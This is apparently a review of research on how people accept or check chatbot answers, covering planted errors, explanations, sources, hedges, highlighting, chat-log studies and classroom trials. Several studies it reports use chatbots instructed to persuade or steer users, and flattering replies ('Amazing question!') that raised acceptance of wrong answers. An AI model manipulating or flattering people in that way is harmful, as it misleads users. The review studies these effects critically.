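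### Trained doctors with flawed advice

Much longer training doesn't seem to make people immune to a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

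Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive sound recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to use the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

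Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

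These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, the flawed advice lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to flawed advice, but not whether the training helped or by how much, because every doctor in the trial had received it. These doctors scored 14 points lower with flawed advice than with sound advice. If untrained doctors would have scored 28 points lower, the training halved the damage. If they would have scored 14 points lower, it made no difference, and if 8 points lower, it made matters worse. The results are compatible with all three possibilities.

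The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT's recommendations, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of flawed advice. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone and 85% with sound advice. Even if she recognized and ignored every flawed recommendation, she would score up to 10 points lower in the flawed group. A third group with no AI advice would have allowed the two effects to be measured separately.

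### Learning how models are trained

Another approach teaches people how a model comes to write as it does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate example answers, then choose which of two responses earns a higher reward. A wrong choice raises their "loss", the measure of error that real training is meant to reduce.

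The researchers randomly assigned US adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analyzed results for 274 of them. In the same session, each participant talked to a GPT-4o agent that tried to get a donation for Save the Children, get money for no stated purpose, or steer them toward a featured hotel.

With the tutorial, participants' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If the agent would have persuaded half of the participants without the tutorial, it would have persuaded about 37% with it. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

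Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, which suggests that something other than lower trust explains why their other effects differed. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and had people choose persuasive messages, so its effect may have come from learning about persuasion rather than learning how training works.

A much shorter lesson had a comparable effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed a randomly chosen group of participants a paragraph warning that someone can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in views by about 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point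 scale. It had no detectable effect on general trust in AI.

The two studies used different tasks, so they can't show whether the role-play adds anything to a plain warning. Both tested people only within minutes of the lesson.

Resisting persuasion is also different from catching a hallucination. People can reasonably disagree about housing policy, and refusing to give to charity isn't a sign of better judgment. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning might work differently on factual beliefs. The model always tried to persuade people in both experiments, so the experiments couldn't test whether the warning would also make people dismiss accurate information, as the Estonian text seemed to do.

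### Knowing about errors and acting on them

Course evaluations often rely on what people say they have learned. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), for example, evaluated a workshop through engagement, self-reported learning and the prompts students wrote. Self-reports can be a poor guide to behavior. In the French trial, pupils' responses to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01) and didn't reliably predict how pupils handled prompts or answers.

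The Estonian pupils who read the longer text said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but their decisions were no better. They didn't report learning significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard of them. If so, they had little to learn from another explanation of hallucination and instead needed a way to find the mistake in a particular solution.

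Knowing more about chatbots might help people once they have decided to check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, those who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to verify its answers, but they were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge affects how people evaluate information rather than how often they seek it. This is a correlation, so people who know more about chatbots may just have been better at answering the questions.

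People's awareness of a language model's limits may also fade as they use it. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study that found "verification drift" among students on a course about law and emerging technologies. The students had learned about these limits, but they became less critical because the answers sounded authoritative and seemed detailed and accurate.

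### Prompting practice without the warnings

A trial could show that prompting skill itself changes checking only if its groups differed in prompting practice and not in what they had heard about errors. None of these trials did that and also measured checking:

| Trial | Difference in teaching | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text on errors and prompting, or a plain introduction | Acceptance of right and wrong solutions |
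| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop on errors and prompting, or no workshop | Choice of prompts, follow-up questions, judgments, scores |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Advice against sycophancy, or general prompting advice | Errors in the model's advice, final accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four ways of teaching prompting | Features of prompts, exam scores |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play as a model, or a video on AI history | Persuasion |

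The table omits the physician trial because its groups didn't differ in what they were taught. Xiao and colleagues isolated prompting instruction best, but they measured students' prompts, not what students did with the answers. Koyuturk and colleagues compared general prompting advice with advice against sycophancy, and neither led to detectably more accurate final decisions.

Puppart and Aru suggest that AI literacy might reduce overreliance through better prompting, because better prompts lead to fewer hallucinations. If so, people would accept fewer errors without checking more often. Their trial couldn't test this idea because everyone saw the same eight solutions.

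The kind of prompting practice also matters. In the French workshop, pupils predicted what a prompt would produce and then compared the answer with their goal, so they practiced evaluating answers as well as writing prompts. A lesson that only gave pupils wording to copy could have a quite different effect on how they check answers, even if their prompts were equally good.

Four groups would be enough to separate these influences. One would learn about errors, another would practice prompting, a third would do both, and the last would spend the same time on an unrelated lesson. Several weeks later, participants would use a chatbot to answer questions with known answers while the researchers recorded which sources they opened. Some of the chatbot's answers, both true and false, would have to be identical for everyone. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether a group accepted fewer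 errors because it had become more careful or because its prompts had produced fewer errors.

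## Experiments on what makes people accept or check an answer

Instead of training readers, researchers can change the answers they read. Users make the same kind of change when they add "explain your reasoning", "say if you're unsure" or "cite your sources" to a prompt, so experiments that change answers show how such prompts might affect users' own judgment.

In most of these experiments, researchers prepared the answers in advance so that everyone saw the same mistakes. This makes the comparisons fair, but participants were reacting to text they hadn't asked for. The explanations or links that users get from their own prompts may be worse than those a researcher picked.

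### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Microsoft tested explanations and sources together. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. They had 308 US adults answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation written by GPT-4o, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither.

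| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw answers with nothing added, they accepted more wrong ones than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

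Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of Theta's right answers by about 9 points and of its wrong answers by about 7. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by about 8.

Explanations also made people less inclined to question the answer. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask was 65% without an explanation and 28% with one. Participants' average confidence in their own final answer was 4.9 on a 7-point scale without an explanation and 5.5 with one. Participants never saw replies to their follow-up questions, so the questions measure the wish to check more than checking itself.

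Whether an explanation helps depends on how often the model is right. Adding one to an answer with sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. At those rates, an explanation improves accuracy overall if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming people would react the same way to a more accurate system. Many chatbots easily do better than that on ordinary questions. Asking for an explanation may therefore be worthwhile, but it isn't a reliable protection against the model's errors, because it is likely to make the user trust them more.

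An explanation can also expose a mistake by contradicting itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so those questions may simply have been easier.

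### Links that few people open

Participants opened at least one source link for only 26% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for every answer that included them.

When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source answered only 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them and just under 20% for people who had none. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The small difference between the other two groups could be due to chance.

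Those links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, so Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might do harm. A model can invent references, so a user who asks for sources and doesn't open them may get an answer that looks better supported but is no more reliable. Asking for sources is most likely to help users who set aside time to check them. Participants who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question instead of one.

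### Hedges and disclaimers

A hedge is part of the answer, so readers can see it without opening anything. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, some of the same researchers tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the hedges reduced overreliance, although the exact wording mattered. Participants could also look things up elsewhere. According to *The Decision to Verify*, searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

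A reader who becomes warier may also reject more right answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 participants. People answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

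- plain advice
- advice with a disclaimer telling people to verify it
- advice with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it

These are the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Version of the advice | Overreliance (accepted wrong advice) | Underreliance (rejected right advice) |
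|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but underreliance seemed to rise, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer appeared to reduce both. To capture both in one measure, Bo and colleagues divided how often people accepted right advice by how often they accepted wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer.

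This improvement was significant (p = 0.04), but it was the only significant one among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could be due to chance. The disclaimer was also the same on every answer, so it is unclear how it would help people tell right advice from wrong. It may have made people reread the argument, which can reveal a mistake in a logic puzzle but helps less with counting beans in a jar. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar task.

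In the jar task, GPT-4o's advice normally ended with a number, but in the implied version people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. This made them less likely to use unhelpful advice, but it reduced their use of helpful advice almost as much. The share who moved at all toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

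Participants saw one fixed piece of advice and couldn't ask questions or consult other sources, so they could follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify the advice only by thinking it through. In everyday use, people could check in other ways, but they would also see the disclaimer far more often, and Bo and colleagues expect that they may learn to ignore it.

A model's hedges could be more useful than a fixed disclaimer if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, but models' stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate which answers are wrong.

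### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where participants could act on it. Participants compared pairs of cars to find which had more cargo space relative to its length, writing their own questions to a search tool based on GPT-3. The tool was usually right about the first two pairs but tended to give a wrong measurement for the third.

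The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to see plain answers, answers with doubtful measurements in red, or answers with doubtful measurements in red and confident ones in green. A measurement counted as doubtful if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the third pair, 26% of those who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors.

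The color highlighting worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking the tool to compare both cars directly, 2 of 19 with plain answers asked a useful follow-up question. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 on the third, where it was often wrong. People therefore checked more when they had more reason to, which a general warning can't achieve.

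The setup helped participants because asking again usually worked. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair, whereas a real chatbot may well repeat its mistake. It also helped that the highlighting marked individual numbers that decided the answer. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting marked any word the model had given a low probability, which can happen just because another word would have worked equally well.

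Most chatbot users can't see these probabilities. They could ask the model to mark the figures most likely to be wrong, but the marks would depend on its self-reported confidence. Neither experiment tested marks made this way.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

People can also check an answer by working it out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied whether people do this when they have access to a chatbot, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

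In the first of three preregistered experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. The researchers let 238 of them, chosen at random, consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short justification.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
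| People consulted it | – | 54.4% of trials | 52.8% of trials |
| People followed it, if consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| People's final answer was right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. Some would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already tend to give. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the trials in which people consulted it, faulty advice lowered accuracy on those trials by about 27 points and caused roughly a third of the errors that people shared with the chatbot.

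Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more of the faulty answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", the adoption of an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their data show that people adopted the answers, but not how much they scrutinized them first. Someone who is convinced by the justification after thinking about it looks the same in the results as someone who copies the answer at once.

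In the third experiment, with 450 people online, the researchers tried to encourage scrutiny. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
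| Right answers on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People became better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to 35, and they didn't reject right answers more often. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time, and when the chatbot was set to be wrong, they remained much less accurate than they were without it.

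The researchers introduced rewards and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. With feedback, people learn directly that the chatbot has misled them, which rarely happens so quickly in ordinary life. If feedback caused most of the effect, caring more about the result would help less than these figures suggest. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit didn't significantly change how well people distinguished good advice from bad, but it lowered their overall accuracy.

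### Who checks, and whether it helps

*The Decision to Verify* reports results for 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, click a web search button or open any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The study found no evidence that participants were more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. They were more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but none of their other judgments about the question mattered.

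The researchers treat trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would probably report less trust, so the link may partly reflect the effect of checking on trust.

The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's tone between plain answers and warm ones that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the warm tone may have made people more agreeable in general. The warm tone had no detectable effect on people's accuracy or on whether they checked answers. Asking for a plain tone might reduce this influence, but the experiment didn't test such a prompt.

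People who consulted other AI tools, such as another chatbot or the AI summary in a search engine, were more accurate. People who visited more ordinary websites were not. It would be a mistake to conclude that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search, for several reasons:

- The link between other AI tools and accuracy was significant only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, and a check mattered most, the link was weak and could be chance.
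- People who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used more of them. The advantage may therefore belong to the kind of person who uses these tools.
- The researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. Someone who searched the web was quite likely to find a page that supported the error.

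For example, when asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, the chatbot answered Venezuela. The researchers counted Colombia as the right answer, but a Wikipedia article also ranks Venezuela higher. Web pages that repeat the chatbot's wrong answers may be why searching didn't help here, while sources did help in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the links were mostly accurate.

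### When people write the prompts

Two smaller pieces of evidence come from people who wrote their own prompts. Before testing the colored highlighting, Spatharioti and colleagues had 51 people compare cars with a tool based on GPT-3.5. On the last pair, where the tool tended to confuse two measurements of cargo space, the results depended on how people had asked:

| Questions asked about the last pair | People | Chose the right car |
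|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

Most people who asked one question and got the task wrong had copied and pasted its central question, while those who asked one question and got the task right had tended to put that question in their own words. People who asked four or more questions had broken the problem into small questions from the start, and the model answered those correctly. They weren't checking a suspicious answer, because nobody in the experiment asked again after receiving a wrong one.

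In ChatBench, by contrast, people lost accuracy by leaving out parts of the question. The two results are compatible if a model needs all the information but handles a calculation better in steps. However, people chose how to ask, so the more careful ones may also have asked more questions. A newer model that looks up each measurement and reasons before answering might need less help.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the prompts that users are often advised to write. Before their main experiment, they watched 16 people each use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases. The researchers then had people try the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking the model for sources, for its confidence or for reasons it might be wrong.

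People asked for sources more often after seeing the suggestions, and ChatGPT provided them in 30 of 47 cases, up from 17 of 48. Checking the sources seemed useful. Across both rounds, people overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in 7 of those.

But the new prompts rarely changed the outcome. People gave the same final answer in 44 of the 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. The study can't show how well such prompts work, because it had so few people and no group that tried again without the suggestions. It does show that the prompts can affect people's confidence without affecting their answers, since confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

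## Records of everyday use and studies over weeks

Most of the experiments so far tested people in a single session, and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. In everyday use, people ask their own questions, nobody marks the answers, and habits have months to form. The evidence on everyday use comes from chat logs, interviews, surveys and a few studies in classrooms or over several weeks. It is closer to real life than the experiments, but weaker on cause and effect because people mostly choose how much to use a chatbot.

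### What users do inside the chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations on the company's Claude.ai site from January 20 to 26, 2026. Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges and filtered out greetings, test messages and small talk. It started from a list of 24 behaviors that it considers signs of safe and effective use, of which 11 are visible in a chat. For each of the 11, Claude Sonnet 4 marked every conversation as showing the behavior or not. These are five of them:

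| What the user did | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Refined the work over several messages | 85.7% |
| Told Claude how to interact | 30% |
| Noticed that Claude might be missing context | 20.3% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% |
| Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% |

Fact-checking was the rarest of the 11 behaviors, appearing in 9% of conversations. Some of the others may have had few facts to check, such as a request for a birthday poem. The coding also counts a conversation with one check the same as a conversation with ten, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the model's labels agreed with those of human readers.

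The 30% figure covers all users who told Claude how to interact. This includes some mitigation prompts, such as "Tell me what you're uncertain about", which Anthropic recommends, but also any other instruction about how to work together, so the share of users who asked Claude to flag its doubts could be far below 30%.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations where they refined the work, 5.6 times the 3.2% rate in the others. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back, but warns that the link is only a correlation. Part of the link may come from the definitions, because someone who questions an answer hasn't simply accepted it and moved on, so the same message could count as both questioning and refining. Longer conversations also give people more chances to question something, and a difficult task could lead to more of both.

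Conversations that produced a document, a program or another finished item, about one in eight, show that the two behaviors don't always go together:

| What the user did | Finished item produced | No finished item |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Refined the work | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

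Users gave more direction and refined the work more often, but they questioned it less and checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points. The samples are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Polished output may make people less suspicious, but Anthropic also suggests more innocent explanations. Facts matter less in the layout of a web page than in a legal analysis, and users can test a program by running it outside the chat, where the log doesn't record it.

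Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own model as the judge and a framework it had helped develop. It also offers courses in these skills. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't easily check how the conversations were coded because they are private. The sample covers one week on one company's site, and Anthropic expects its users to be more comfortable with AI than most people.

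### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

The index would not count a check that a user makes by opening a textbook after reading Claude's answer. To learn about such checks, Anthropic had an AI interviewer question 129 people who had registered for one of its courses. In *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that 51% of them described comparing Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a colleague or another AI.

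This is compatible with the 8.7% in the index, because the index counts conversations of all kinds, whereas the interviews count people, each describing a piece of work they remembered. The interviewees were also unusually committed users. About two-thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, and about as many had at least six months' experience. Still, the interviews suggest that a good deal of checking doesn't appear in chat logs.

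Sixty-two people named something that made checking hard. The most common obstacle was not knowing the subject well enough, although Anthropic had expected time pressure. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Better prompting may not help much with this problem, because someone can ask for sources and still be unable to tell whether the sources support the answer.

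Eighteen people described an error they had missed at first, and half of them said it had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it recommends anything, and others approve each step of a long task instead of only the result. These accounts show how practice can lead to more checking, but they rely on the memories of about nine people and leave out anyone who never discovered an error.

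### New and long-standing users

In February 2026, Anthropic said it planned to compare new and experienced users on the behaviors in its index. Two other Anthropic reports compare these groups on related behavior, but not on fact-checking.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The long-standing users refined their work with Claude more often and, according to the news site The Decoder, were about 9 percentage points less likely to just give it an instruction. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. This success gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

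Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so one in which the user accepted a convincing falsehood and left satisfied could count as a success. The result suggests that long-standing users get more of what they want, perhaps partly because they prompt better, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring supervision. It examines Claude Code, a programming tool that can edit files and run commands. At the time of the study, the tool asked permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking.

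| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without asking | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions also aren't always checks on Claude's work. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

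Users may lose little scrutiny when they stop approving each step. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, takes this as a sign that many click without reading. It used the figure to justify a new default setting on several of its plans, under which the tool asks for permission less often. But careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users read them. Finding out would require inserting harmful requests and counting how many users refuse them.

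Neither report follows a random group of people from their first day. The data on interruptions and permissions cover people who joined after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day and probably differed from casual users from the start.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that checks the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab followed adults in the US and UK for a month, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. They recruited 105 people and analyzed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

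In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward, they judged the same items again, and finally they judged new items on their own.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the chatbot compared with before | +21.3 points |
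| New items judged alone after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The chatbot helped people with the items they discussed, but there is no sign that they learned to spot fakes themselves. Whether they got worse is less certain. A clear drop appeared only right after they had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still waiting to be told the answer. At the start of the last session, before they had used it that day, the decline was smaller and could have been due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise).

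The study also had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so accuracy might have dropped because people were bored by the third session. The last items may also have been harder, since the whole study used only 49. The drop came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people hadn't just started calling more things real, which would have raised it.

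Rani and colleagues tested how well people could judge a claim without help, an ability they need to check a chatbot's answer themselves. The study provides little evidence on whether people check a chatbot that makes mistakes, because the researchers had removed the six items that their system misjudged. Trusting the system was therefore usually sensible, and participants had little chance to learn where it fails.

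By a keyword count, participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. Their questioning of it also went up, from 12.8% to 15.6%, but that difference wasn't significant.

Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. The researchers classed about a fifth as becoming dependent on the chatbot, based on participants' written comments. These groups are not clearly separate, since the paper uses the same comments from one participant to illustrate both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

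The chatbot's conversational style may also matter. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047). But this was one of many correlations the researchers examined, and they didn't assign people to different conversational styles. Users could ask a chatbot for guiding questions instead of the answer, though the study didn't test such a prompt.

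### Students who turned down correct advice

People don't always trust a chatbot at first. In autumn 2023, students at a US university took short quizzes in mathematics, science, economics and public health with help from ChatGPT (running GPT-4) instead of their usual student tutors. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 315 conversations from 182 students, each about one quiz problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether ChatGPT's replies were correct and relevant and whether the student followed them.

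Students didn't follow the advice in about 48% of conversations. The published counts show what they were rejecting:

| ChatGPT's replies | Conversations | Student followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but not relevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students turned down correct, relevant advice in 81 conversations and got the problem wrong in 46 of them. Zheng and colleagues note that this was more common than following wrong advice and failing, and conclude that students thought critically and didn't rely too much on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong, so students had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

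Students rejected 38% of ChatGPT's correct, relevant advice and followed 54% of its wrong advice. They followed correct advice only 8 points more often than wrong advice, and with so few wrong replies, that gap could easily be due to chance. The students were wary of ChatGPT, but there is little sign that they could tell when its advice was wrong.

The labels are a weak point. Students who followed wrong advice got the problem right in 17 of 30 cases (57%), slightly more often than those who followed correct, relevant advice (50%). Wrong advice is unlikely to have been more useful. The researchers counted a conversation as wrong if ChatGPT contradicted itself, so some of these conversations probably contained the right answer too. They also checked GPT-4o's labels against human ones on fewer than 30 conversations.

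A student could also follow ChatGPT's advice by using a formula it gave rather than copying its answer. One student got the correct formula for entropy from ChatGPT but apparently entered the temperature in Celsius instead of kelvins, a mistake that checking ChatGPT's reply would not have caught.

Students had only 30 minutes with ChatGPT in each session, and 87 of the 182 used it for just one problem. The study therefore can't show what longer practice does. Many students had little experience with chatbots in 2023 and were used to human tutors, so students today may start with very different habits.

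### AI literacy and what people say about themselves

Surveys can record checking that doesn't appear in chat logs. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at a US university and interviewed 14. He sorted students by the statements they agreed with most. "Strategic" users said, for example, that they verify facts against authoritative sources, while "dependent" users said they put AI suggestions into their drafts with little revision. About 34% were strategic and 4.5%, or 17 students, were dependent. Most of the rest used AI mainly to polish their writing or to develop ideas in conversation with it.

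Students with higher AI literacy were more likely to be strategic. Each extra point on a seven-point literacy scale was associated with 89% lower odds of being dependent rather than strategic, while each extra point for past AI use was associated with almost seven times the odds.

Both figures probably overstate the associations, because the literacy score already included past use. If the score is a simple average of knowledge and past use, as the reported averages suggest, the two associations can be separated using the published results. An extra point of knowledge is then associated with about two-thirds lower odds of being dependent, and an extra point of past use with slightly more than double the odds. These estimates are still rough, because only 17 students were dependent.

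The survey doesn't show that using AI makes people careless. The strategic group included some students who refused to use AI on principle and so had less experience with it. The link with knowledge is also partly due to how the survey measured knowledge, since its questions included whether students can detect errors in AI text. A student who claims to detect errors will probably also claim to look for them.

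In the interviews, by contrast, students described moving from dependent to strategic use over several semesters. All 14 had encountered invented citations, and Hossain reports that students learned to verify mainly by experimenting, not from formal teaching. One student changed how she used AI after realizing that her grades were rising but she wasn't learning anything, which is a different motive from catching hallucinations.

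In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, a study led by Aalto University in Finland, 246 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test (Fernandes, Villa et al., 2024). They got about 13 right, 3 more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by 4. A second experiment found the same pattern with 452 people, including a group without AI, and paid participants for judging their own performance accurately.

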